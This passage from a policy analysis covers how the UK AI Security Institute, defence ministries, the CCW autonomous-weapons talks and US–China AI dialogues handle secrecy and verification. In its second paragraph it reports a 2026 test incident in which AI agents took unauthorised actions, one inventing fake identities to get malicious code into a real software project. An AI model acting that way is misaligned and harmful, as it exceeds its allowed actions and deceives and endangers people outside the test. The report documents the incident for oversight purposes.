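The institute's first results, published in May 2024, were partial and identified the five tested models only by colour names, according to Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024). The institute later became more open. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States that had Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the company announced the model. It also publishes surveys of the whole field. The UK government's *Inaugural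 report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarises one, which found that the length of some hacking tasks AI could complete alone was doubling about every eight months.

The institute has also reported its own mistakes. In July 2026 it gave AI agents internet access during hacking tests and switched off some safeguards. Agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 test runs, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). One agent, running on Mythos 5, invented online identities and tried unsuccessfully to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a real software project. According to Eastern Eye, the institute reported the incident to the National Cyber Security Centre and the data protection regulator, and admitted that it should have supervised the agents more closely. Officials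 would have had a motive to suppress these embarrassing findings if they could easily do so, although the people the agents contacted might have exposed them anyway.

In a description of its methods, the AI Safety Institute (2024) said that it kept the details of its tests confidential to prevent manipulation. It aimed to publish only some results, with restrictions on "proprietary, sensitive, or national security-related information". By its first anniversary, the institute had evaluated 16 models. Ilott and Leung, then its director and chief technology officer, wrote in *Our First Year* that it could not release all the results because they often contained sensitive material.

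These restrictions give companies and security agencies grounds to object to a report, but they do not show who decides. The agreements under which companies share their models do not appear to be public. Even without a contractual right to block a report, a company has some influence because access is voluntary and it could withhold its next model. An intelligence service could probably insist that any finding based on its own information stay secret. There is no public evidence that either has blocked a report, though a successful objection might never become public.

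As of August 2026, AI testing in Britain was still voluntary, so there was no testing law with a security exemption to examine. In 2024 the government had planned to put the institute on a statutory footing, which Ilott and Leung called a critical step towards giving it power and independence. In July 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament that legislation might eventually form part of the government's approach. Without legislation, a minister could probably bypass Parliament and stop the institute from publishing, much as the White House stopped CAISI.

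### Exemptions from the transparency standard

Since February 2024, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard has required British government departments to publish records of some of the AI tools they use, explaining what each tool does and how officials use it. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) applies this requirement to tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact directly with the public.

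The policy exempts any organisation that the Freedom of Information Act does not cover. That includes the three main intelligence services, GCHQ, MI5 and MI6, although the policy never names them. The Act dates from 2000, so the services probably did not have to lobby for an exemption from the AI standard.

The Ministry of Defence, by contrast, was among the first departments that had to comply. It decides what to publish as if someone had requested the full record under the Freedom of Information Act.

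| Invented example | How the ministry would answer the request | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot that answers questions about joining the army | Release everything | A full record |
| Software that helps decide who may enter a naval base | Release part | A record with some details removed or made vaguer |
| A tool whose existence is secret | Neither confirm nor deny that it exists | Nothing |

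This is narrower than the exemption in the EU's AI Act, because the ministry has to consider each tool and each piece of information separately. But the ministry may not have to explain much when it leaves something out. One of the policy's sample entries gives only "national security" as the reason, while another explains that details of the data could help someone evade the tool.

An outsider who finds no record cannot tell whether the ministry has no such tool or has a secret one. New Zealand similarly could not tell whether American warships carried nuclear weapons. The policy does not provide for outside review of these decisions, although anyone can make a request under the Freedom of Information Act and appeal to the Information Commissioner if the ministry refuses.

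Under the policy, "the public" includes people of any nationality, anywhere in the world. Read literally, the policy could cover software that helps the armed forces choose targets abroad. It was probably written with benefits and passports in mind. The ministry could also use the Act's defence exemption to withhold the details.

### The defence ministry checks itself

The Ministry of Defence's main rules on AI are in a directive called JSP 936, the public part of which is *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). The directive covers everything from personnel software to autonomous vehicles. Staff rate the ethical risk that would remain after safeguards by how likely and how severe the harm would be. The most serious cases go to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or exceptionally to a minister. The parts of the ministry that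 run the projects can approve minor risks themselves. Staff must stop using a system if it is causing severe harm.

Each major part of the ministry must also appoint a senior officer for responsible AI and submit a yearly statement of assurance, backed by auditable evidence. These rules are demanding, but the officials who approve projects and receive the statements all work for the ministry or run it. Parliament gets its assurance through ministers. The cover note also describes the directive as in many ways an "ideal end state", because many of the tools needed to apply it were unfinished.

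The directive calls for as much transparency as security allows. Before publishing the first part, the ministry replaced references to some internal policies with a standard phrase, and said this did not materially affect the content. The directive's second part, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not available to the public, according to Military Ethics' *Supporting Resources*. The ministry has good reason to withhold its assessment of a particular weapon, but less reason to withhold the general method, since it could remove any sensitive examples, as it did with the references in the first part. It has published a general report on how its responsible AI officers are applying the rules, as UK Defence Journal reported in 2025.

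Under JSP 936, whether a system complies depends on how it operates, including whether people keep meaningful control over it throughout its life. The document has no list of forbidden systems. This lets the ministry adapt the safeguards to each case, but a foreign inspector could not tell by looking at a drone whether it complied. The inspector would need training records, test results and operating instructions, which the ministry would be far more reluctant to show than the drone itself.

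### Refusing to define autonomous weapons

In December 2023, after a year-long inquiry into AI in weapons, a House of Lords committee asked for clearer limits. It wanted the government to define a fully autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets with lethal force without further human intervention, and to define partly autonomous weapons separately. The committee was not hostile to the armed forces. *Proceed in Harmony* (2024), by Drone Wars, a group that campaigns against armed drones, described the committee's members as drawn entirely from Britain's political and security establishment.

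In the Ministry of Defence's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024), the government refused to adopt any definition of autonomous weapon systems "at this time". Its main reason was that many people in the international debate wanted to use official definitions as the starting point for a treaty banning certain weapons. The ministry called this a threat to British defence interests at the worst possible time, given Russia's war in Ukraine. It expected adversaries to use legal limits to hold back legitimate research elsewhere while pursuing unsafe and irresponsible uses themselves.

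The ministry also objected that the committee's definition depended on what a weapon could do. A ban based on it might cover a weapon capable of acting alone even if its users had prevented it from doing so. This is a real difficulty, but the government could have proposed better wording.

The Pentagon already had a definition much like the committee's, and Palantir, an American software company that supplies armed forces, recommended it to the inquiry as a model. Having this definition did not oblige the United States to accept a ban. Nine months after refusing to adopt a definition, the British ministry described an "autonomous system" in JSP 936 as one that can pursue goals that people set and choose between courses of action without depending on human oversight. The ministry wrote this description for internal use, and it covers autonomous systems in general, not only weapons. Still,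 it suggests that the ministry objected less to defining autonomy than to giving treaty negotiators a definition they could use.

The ministry was protecting its freedom to develop weapons, not a secret. Doing so may well be in the state's interest if rivals would cheat, but the refusal made a treaty harder to negotiate before anyone had worked out whether inspectors could verify it.

The ministry gave way on matters less important to it. After the committee complained about secrecy around the ministry's AI ethics panel, the ministry promised to publish the panel's membership and minutes. It later released the *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024). It did not agree to publish its yearly spending on AI, arguing that AI was usually a small part of a larger programme and as hard to price separately as the AI in a smartphone. For classified programmes, it promised to give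 Parliament suitable information through "appropriate mechanisms".

The Lords disagreed about how cautious to be. In the debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024), Lord Houghton, a former head of the armed forces who had served on the committee, urged the government not to let "undue caution" hold back progress.

The defence secretary presented the reply to Parliament, so it is better evidence of a defence ministry's position than anything published about France and the AI Act. But it was also the whole government's position. No internal papers are available to show whether the Foreign Office wanted a definition and lost the argument.

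### The Paris declaration

In February 2025 Britain and the United States declined to sign the leaders' declaration at the AI Action Summit in Paris. About 60 countries signed, including China. The British government agreed with much of the text but felt it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Twycross (2025), a minister in the Lords, gave the same explanation in a letter that July.

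Britain complained that the declaration did not address national security enough, whereas a government worried about its secrets would normally want an international text to mention the subject less. The declaration would not have let inspectors into GCHQ or limited any weapon, so the agencies had little reason to resist it. Five months earlier, Britain had also signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, which was binding but exempted national security.

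Before the government explained its decision, there were reports that Britain would not sign the summit's AI declaration because the United States disliked the wording, which included references to "sustainable and inclusive" AI (The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign ‘inclusive’ AI declaration at summit*). The prime minister's office denied this, and the same article quotes a spokesman as saying, "This isn't about the US." Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told the BBC it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*).

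Britain signed a separate agreement on sustainability at the same summit, so it probably did not object to the declaration's mention of sustainability. It may have wanted to avoid a quarrel with a new American president. The Law Gazette suggested that the two countries had opposite reasons for not signing, since Britain found the declaration too vague while Vance warned against too much regulation. Neither explanation depends on pressure from a British security agency, and no published document shows any.

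### Why Britain differs from Washington

GCHQ and the NSA do similar work, so both gain from early access to new models and have reasons to keep some findings secret. Differences between their interests therefore do not explain why the British institute kept publishing.

The institute's design probably helped, because GCHQ already shares staff and research with it and can learn what it discovers without taking over the testing. In Washington, by contrast, officials fought over which department should be in charge. But being in a civilian department did not protect CAISI once the White House wanted it to stop publishing. The British institute has no stronger legal protection and depends on ministers who value its reputation abroad.

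The nationality of the developers may matter more. Most frontier developers are American, and even London-based Google DeepMind belongs to an American company. A British report on the weaknesses of an American model does little harm to British industry, and it gives Britain, which has few frontier developers, some influence over the technology. Similarly, CAISI in the United States published mainly about Chinese models, so both governments have been most open about foreign products.

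British ministers have not yet had to choose, as the White House did, between publishing a damaging result and protecting a leading national company. The defence ministry's systems are a closer comparison, because publishing results on them would reveal the British government's own weaknesses. The ministry does not publish test results for individual weapons, and the institute has no power to demand them.

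## Negotiations on autonomous weapons and military AI

In 2024 Britain's defence ministry refused to define autonomous weapons because it expected treaty negotiators to use the definition as a starting point. Those negotiators mostly meet in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as landmines and incendiary bombs. Since 2014 they have discussed weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention. In November 2026 they agreed to start drawing up rules, but did not decide whether the rules would be binding.

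### The consensus rule

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has 128 members and decides by consensus. Any member can block a proposal by objecting, which makes each one a veto player in Tsebelis's sense. Delegates speak from instructions cleared by their governments, so a defence ministry that controls those instructions can block a proposal that its own diplomats and the other 127 states support. In the Council of the EU, by contrast, France could not have blocked the AI Act without allies.

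A state can also stall the CCW by objecting only to procedure. *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (Varella, 2025) describes delegations that refused to confirm the rules of procedure, kept out observers or insisted that a meeting stay informal. The members' meeting of November 2025, planned for three days, lasted 31 minutes.

The frustrated majority can leave and write a treaty elsewhere, as governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the talks on autonomous weapons, mentioned this risk to Reuters in March 2026 (Le Poidevin (2026), in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*). Singapore's delegate replied in September that a treaty without the leading military powers would hardly be effective. Still, the possibility gives those powers a reason to concede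 enough to keep everyone in Geneva. Russia, the United States, Britain, India and Israel, each of which can block agreement in the CCW, all praised it that month as the right place for the talks.

### What the experts agreed and what they cut

In 2023 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons asked a group of government experts to agree on the elements of an "instrument", leaving open whether it would be a binding treaty. The group held 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised a draft called the "rolling text" as the talks went on.

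After years of failing to do so, the group agreed on a definition. The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The final version covers any weapon capable of doing this, whatever its makers designed it for. According to a United Nations transcript of 4 September 2026, In den Bosch told delegates that the group had considered and rejected definitions based on a weapon's purpose. He also explained an exception for targets that people have chosen. A missile that an officer fires at a particular enemy formation may fall outside the definition, but a drone sent to find and attack any tank in an area falls inside it, because the drone selects which tanks to hit.

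Britain accepted this definition although its defence ministry had earlier objected to a definition based on capability. Accepting it committed Britain to little, since the group called the definition provisional and the text is not legally binding.

The experts adopted their report in the early hours of 5 September. Human Rights Watch, a campaign group that has long sought a treaty, listed what the final text had lost:

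- references to the design and development of weapons;
- any law other than international humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict;
- ethical considerations;
- the ideas of predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability (being able to reconstruct afterwards how a weapon reached a decision).

The group blamed certain states, "including Russia and the United States", for insisting on changes to provisions that most others supported. The public record does not show which of the two asked for each cut, partly because delegates discussed the hardest paragraphs in informal sessions. Other delegations regretted the loss of further provisions. Ireland had wanted legal reviews of weapons after modification, and Norway had wanted a human to authorise any material change to a weapon's mission or targets. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had wanted bans on unpredictable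 autonomous weapons and on those that target people.

In den Bosch made some of the cuts himself to keep the talks alive. On 3 September he removed a paragraph on manufacturing and other matters. Some delegations would not accept the word "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, and he feared that "should" would weaken duties that states already had. United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of that day's meeting, records Armenia praising the remaining reliability safeguards. Switzerland and Brazil warned against diluting the text any further. Less than two days later the references to reliability were gone, and both countries accepted the result.

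They gave way for much the same reason as the European Parliament did over the AI Act. Without a consensus, three years of work would have produced no agreed text, and they would have lost much more from that than a government content with existing law would have.

Of the cuts to the text, defence ministries probably benefited most from the removal of design and development. A rule on those stages would affect laboratories, contractors and purchasing offices years before anyone fires a weapon. Without such a rule, the text deals mainly with how armed forces use weapons, the kind of limit Vaynman and Volpe suggested for AI.

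### Two more years

The CCW's members hold a review conference every five years. Before the November 2026 conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on a set of rules. By early September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, 70 of them CCW members. Those 70 make up about 55 per cent of the membership, enough for a simple majority, but the CCW decides by consensus.

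The conference ran past four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. Members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They left open whether it would be legally binding. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reported that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, while large arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Consensus decisions involve no vote, so these numbers come from what governments said. Some formal meetings were also cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure.

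The experts were previously asked to list elements, and are now asked to work out an accord by a fixed date. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, called the result a "watered-down mandate". Ireland and several other states had said in September that they would not accept another round of general discussion. The new mandate gives them slightly more than a general discussion, but the states that oppose a treaty can still refuse one in 2028.

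### Five governments and their defence ministries

Governments had set out their positions at a preparatory meeting the week after the experts finished. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, another automatic transcript, records the speeches.

| Government | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States | Several more years of detailed work on how existing law applies, with voluntary exchanges about national practice |
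| Russia | No convincing case for new limits; each state should choose its own methods of human control |
| Britain | A new mandate with broad support that draws on legal, military and technical expertise; no call for a treaty |
| India | More time for deliberation; no rules that stigmatise the technology or impede legitimate research |
| Israel | More discussion; the experts' text does not settle what kind of agreement should follow |

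Russia made the broadest case against new rules. Its delegate argued that autonomous weapons have large advantages and can reduce harm to civilians. India's delegate stressed that countries "inhabit different security realities". China asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept.

Diplomats seldom reveal in speeches who wrote their instructions, so evidence of a defence ministry's influence has to come from elsewhere. For Britain, it comes from the defence ministry's 2024 reply to the House of Lords, in which the ministry objected more to a treaty than to talks. Britain's softer position in 2026 is consistent with that reply. In 2023, Russian diplomats gave the expert group a paper setting out their armed forces' concept for developing and using weapons with AI. This shows that the diplomats were presenting military policy, but not that the military had overruled anyone.

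The Indian and Israeli speeches are weaker evidence. Both governments wanted to keep talking without committing themselves, as a defence ministry developing such weapons would want. But a foreign ministry worried about hostile neighbours could want the same thing.

### Directive 3000.09

Much more is public about the United States, whose delegates defend a policy that the Pentagon wrote. The office of the under secretary of defence for policy issued both the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, and the original *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). Most of the office's officials are civilians, and it is separate from the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

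The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* stresses that the directive neither bans these weapons nor requires a "human in the loop", a phrase that Pentagon policy never uses. Pentagon organisations need approval from senior officials to develop an autonomous weapon unless it is exempt, as cyber weapons are.

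Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs have to approve such a weapon before development, and a similar group decides again before troops receive it. The deputy secretary of defence can waive these reviews if the military need is urgent. The 2023 version of the directive added a working group to help with the reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). All of these officials work for the Pentagon. Human Rights Watch (2023) asked the Pentagon to make the reviews transparent and limit waivers, and pointed out that the directive does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones.

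The directive's language has also reached the Geneva negotiations. The draft under discussion in March 2026 called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", which is close to the Pentagon's phrase. American delegates praised the final text for explaining human judgment and control. They had less reason to resist a principle their armed forces already accepted.

President Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 gave Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, 90 days to update the directive, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. Trump signed it on 5 June 2026, so the deadline fell on 3 September, the day in den Bosch circulated his revised draft. American diplomats were therefore negotiating over human judgment while the Pentagon was due to rewrite its own policy on the subject, which gave them a practical reason to avoid firm commitments.

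It is not publicly clear whether Hegseth met the deadline. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending and argued for tighter definitions, because people use the term "autonomous weapons" for several things. If the new directive relaxes the requirement for human judgment, the Pentagon will have changed the American position in Geneva without negotiating.

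### Summits and General Assembly votes

Governments that found the talks in Geneva too slow have also tried voluntary commitments. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. A similar number endorsed a "blueprint for action" in Seoul in 2024, but China did not.

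The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026) describes the hosts' proposed commitment, under which countries would keep human oversight of military AI, assess its risks, test it thoroughly and be transparent about how they make decisions with it in conflicts. Fewer than half of the countries present signed (35 of 85, by press counts). The United States and China declined.

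Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma". In such a dilemma, each country does better without limits on its military AI, whatever its rival does, but both would do better if both accepted limits than if neither did. Reliable verification would help, because if one country dropped its limits, the other would find out and soon drop its own.

The dilemma is a good reason to refuse limits on what weapons may do in battle but a poor reason to refuse testing, because an army benefits from weapons that work whether or not its enemy tests its own. The refusals at A Coruña therefore need further explanation, such as reluctance to promise transparency or a general dislike of international commitments.

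In the UN General Assembly no state has a veto, but resolutions like these do not bind anyone.

| Resolution on autonomous weapons | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| First Committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |

All UN members debate disarmament in the First Committee before the final vote. The committee's 2025 resolution asked the CCW to complete its elements "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). The United States voted for the first two resolutions and against the third. Written Pentagon policy does not explain the switch, because Directive 3000.09 had not changed between the votes, but the president and defence secretary had.

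In December 2025, the General Assembly also adopted a broader resolution on AI in the military domain, which led to three days of talks in Geneva the following June. The talks covered matters outside the CCW's definition, such as software that recommends targets to a commander. According to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026), the United States stayed away and Russia's delegate firmly opposed any binding measure. Most participants thought more talks would be useful.

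### Why outsiders cannot easily check

A drone could be set to show an operator any vehicle it finds and wait for permission to attack, or to attack without waiting. An inspector who measured, weighed or X-rayed the drone would find no difference between the two settings. At Votkinsk, by contrast, American inspectors could tell a banned missile from a permitted one by its second stage.

The CCW's definition of an autonomous weapon helps a little. A drone with both a human-controlled and an autonomous setting can act alone, so it would count as autonomous even if its owner promised never to use that setting. But an army could load the autonomous software after the inspector had left. To rule this out, the inspector would need to examine the code and control later updates. On 4 September, Türkiye put on record that nothing in the experts' report should require a state to share source code or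 training data.

Checking whether a human exercised judgment over a particular attack is harder still. The evidence would be operational data, such as what the sensors detected, which target the software proposed, who approved it and how long they took. An operator who approved 40 targets in 40 seconds probably exercised little judgment. An enemy with the same data could learn what the weapon recognises, how fast it reacts and how to jam or deceive it.

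An army could reduce this risk by keeping the records itself and publishing a digital fingerprint of each one immediately after the strike. If investigators later asked about a disputed strike, the army could show them only that record, and they could check it against the fingerprint to detect any later alteration. This method would not reveal strikes the army never recorded.

Such records depend on traceability, so its removal from the September text matters for verification. Stop Killer Robots had argued in March that people also need predictability, reliability and explainability to understand what a weapon will do. A rule that kept all four words would have required armed forces to build systems whose decisions someone could examine later, though it would not have admitted inspectors, because the CCW has no inspectorate.

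Outsiders currently know very little about the use of fully autonomous weapons. Burkhalter (2026) reports in *Will killer robots be banned after a conference in Geneva?* that the UN and the ICRC could not confirm at a press conference in August 2026 whether anyone had ever used one. Reports of Ukrainian drones with AI did not settle the question, because a human might still have been in control.

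### Existing law and shared reviews

Russia and the United States argue that existing law is enough. International humanitarian law already forbids attacks on civilians and indiscriminate attacks, whatever the weapon. On this view, a commander who sends out an unreliable drone is as responsible as one who fires artillery at random. A new rule might ban a system that would hit fewer civilians than a tired soldier. The American delegate also warned that states have joined different treaties, so a text that restates the law carelessly could impose duties that some of them never accepted.

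Supporters of a treaty answer that the law binds people and states, not machines, and may leave nobody accountable when a weapon behaves unexpectedly. Existing law also does not specify how much an operator must understand about a weapon before using it. The United States partly conceded this in September, when its delegate said that the experts still needed to explain how existing rules apply and when a modified weapon needs a new review. If the experts need several more years to work that out, armies cannot be sure of the answers now.

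The argument against disclosure is stronger for some kinds of information than for others. An enemy could use a drone's detailed failure rates to decide when to attack or how to hide. But a government could publish the steps of its legal review, the rank of the officials who approve a weapon and the number of waivers it has granted without revealing how any weapon works. It could also describe its test methods in general terms, for instance by confirming that it retests weapons after every major software update.

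The United States proposed voluntary exchanges about how states meet their legal obligations, calling them "a confidence building and transparency measure". India suggested that states use the CCW to compare how they apply the agreed principles at home. Both governments evidently think they can discuss their reviews without revealing designs, so secrecy does not justify refusing all transparency. However, outsiders would still need operational records to learn what a weapon did on a particular day, because a published procedure only describes what an army is supposed to do.

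### The ban on blinding lasers

Parties to the CCW have overcome military objections before. In the 1980s Sweden and Switzerland began seeking a ban on lasers that blind soldiers, and the ICRC later campaigned for one too. The Pentagon resisted because American forces used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and officers feared that a ban would expose soldiers to accusations whenever one of these lasers injured someone's eyes. Some American officials also argued that blinding an enemy was no crueller than killing him.

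By 1995 the US Army was close to buying a laser that soldiers could mount on a rifle. Its stated purpose was to find and disable enemy optical sights, but it could also destroy the eyes of anyone looking through them. Campaigners publicised the programme, and members of Congress objected. The Pentagon also had to consider the danger to its own soldiers, because a Chinese company had started offering a portable blinding laser for sale. On 1 September William Perry, the defence secretary, announced that the United States would not use lasers designed to cause permanent blindness and would support a ban. The CCW's members adopted one six weeks later, and the Army cancelled its rifle laser.

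The protocol bans the use and transfer of laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. It permits lasers for range-finding, bomb guidance and attacks on enemy optics, even if they sometimes blind someone by accident. The armed forces kept nearly all the lasers they valued. The protocol doesn't require inspections, so no agency had to open its sites to inspectors.

Perry, like Gorbachev on missile inspections, was a political leader who overruled part of the military once he had decided that the ban served the whole country better. His decision was easier because so few soldiers depended on the banned weapon and because the ban defined the weapon by its purpose. The experts rejected that approach for autonomous weapons in 2026, with some reason, since a software change can give a weapon a new purpose. But a definition based on capability covers many more of the weapons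 that armed forces want.

The Pentagon now has far more at stake than one rifle laser. In the autumn of 2026 Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the American military's drone programmes. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November set a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin work. If it meets that target, the Pentagon will have had a command dedicated to autonomous weapons for about a year when the Geneva talks are due to finish.

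## China's armed forces and the US–China talks on AI

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the armed force of the Chinese Communist Party and takes orders from the party's Central Military Commission, a small body chaired by Xi Jinping. The ministries that talk to foreigners about AI answer to the State Council, China's cabinet, which does not command the PLA. American and Chinese officials have held talks on AI since 2024, and no published account reports that a military officer from either country took part.

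### Two chains of command

China's Ministry of National Defence mainly handles relations with foreign armed forces and commands no troops. When Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, wanted to speak to someone with real military authority in August 2024, he met a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission.

The foreign ministry has even less access to information about military AI. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis of the agencies on both sides, it lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct the PLA or the stronger civilian ministries. The commerce ministry, which handles trade talks, cannot make the armed forces comply either. The military assesses commercial AI through its own channel. Since 2018, teams under the Central Military Commission have looked for useful advances in cities such as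 Shenzhen and Xi'an and passed their assessments up the military hierarchy.

If American negotiators asked how many Chinese drones can attack without a human's approval, the Chinese diplomats probably would not know. They could ask the PLA but could not make it answer, and they could appeal only to the party leadership. This is an inference from how authority over the PLA is structured, because no minutes of such an exchange are public. Soviet diplomats were in a similar position when their generals kept missile figures from them.

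Two older episodes show that Chinese civilian officials can be poorly informed about military activity. The PLA destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a missile on 11 January 2007, and the foreign ministry took 12 days to confirm it. In January 2011 the PLA publicly flew a new stealth fighter for the first time while Robert Gates, the American defence secretary, was in Beijing. Gates wrote in his memoir, *Duty* (2014), that President Hu Jintao and the civilians around him seemed not to have known. Neither proves that the PLA defied Hu, who also chaired the Central Military Commission. He may have approved both programmes without being told when the tests would take place.

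Xi leads the party, the state and the Central Military Commission, so he can overrule both the diplomats and the generals. The PLA is therefore not a veto player under Tsebelis's formal rule. Xi has also purged senior officers. Liu Guozhi, who ran the commission's science and technology arm until 2021, disappeared from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' list of members in March 2026, according to Asia Society. But after dismissing a general, Xi still has to judge whether the next one's warning about foreign inspectors is true. Gorbachev had other agencies check his military's warnings, but no public evidence shows whether Xi has done the same for AI. If the PLA has an informal veto, it depends on the PLA's control of information and on how little Xi wants a particular agreement.

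### Geneva, May 2024

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their governments should discuss the risks of AI. Officials from the two governments met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Each government then published a readout, or official summary, of the meeting.

Neither government listed a defence ministry, an armed service or an intelligence agency in its delegation to the US–China talks on AI. The American delegation came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led it. Yang Tao, who headed the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. China's readout, as translated by Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy,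 lists officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the party's foreign affairs office.

The Pentagon could still have commented on the American position, because the National Security Council's job is to reconcile departments' views. The party's foreign affairs office may have given the PLA a similar opportunity, but this is a guess based on the office's role.

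Both readouts state that AI brings risks as well as benefits, and they record no other result. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China. CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) reports that the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry and asked for the United Nations to be the main forum for global rules.

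Analysts disagree about what went wrong. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame a mismatch between Washington's technical experts and Beijing's political officials. They also say the meeting focused on military uses of AI, which neither government's readout mentions. Asia Society says both governments sent generalists from diplomatic and national security offices who had no authority over the most advanced models. The published delegation lists fit Asia Society's account better. China also did not have its arms control department lead the talks, which suggests that it saw them as part of managing relations with Washington rather than a step towards military limits.

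### Human control of nuclear weapons

Six months later, Biden and Xi held their last meeting, in Lima, and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was the first time the two countries' leaders had jointly ruled out a military use of AI. In the summer of 2026, Asia Society still called it the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

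The two militaries gave up very little in the statement, because the negotiators were bargaining over when and how to announce a policy that each side already followed. American policy already required a human in every step critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In China, the party has always kept that decision for its top leaders, and a machine able to launch missiles would weaken the party's control as much as any foreign treaty could. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither country made its restraint depend on the other's.

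Neither government offered a way to verify the statement. Outsiders would have to examine the software that connects sensors, commanders and launch crews, which is highly secret. Without that access, they could not tell a false promise from a true one. Because the statement did not require the Pentagon or the PLA to disclose anything, it is weak evidence of how either would respond to an agreement that did.

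### The trade officials take over

The Geneva talks lapsed when Donald Trump returned to office. Anthropic's Mythos, which can find software flaws, revived interest in them in the spring of 2026. At a summit in Beijing that May, Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks. China's foreign ministry confirmed the agreement on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House made no formal announcement. Trump told Fox News it was hard to agree on guardrails "when we are competing with each other", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, described a narrower aim of keeping the most powerful models away from criminals and other non-state groups.

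The AI talks grew out of the trade negotiations with China, which Bessent was already leading. On 20 September he met Vice-Premier He Lifeng, his counterpart on trade, in New York and proposed a system for warning each other of AI incidents affecting national security. According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), the proposal left out American controls on chip exports. Four days later China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism" (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

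*China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the results of Xi's visit to Washington. The seventh item sets up an AI dialogue and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". A separate paragraph below the list reports that the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The American readout has nearly the same words on AI, except that it uses Trump's term "super intelligence".

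The Chinese list separately presents an agreement between the "two sides" on AI incidents and one between "the Chinese and U.S. militaries" on military crises. This is slight evidence about who controls each issue. Neither text specifies which channel would carry news of an accident with a military AI system. The simplest reading is that the armed forces kept their own affairs out of the trade officials' channel, though nobody has published a document showing that they asked for this.

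| Meeting | Who led | What came out of it | Armed forces |
|---|---|---|---|
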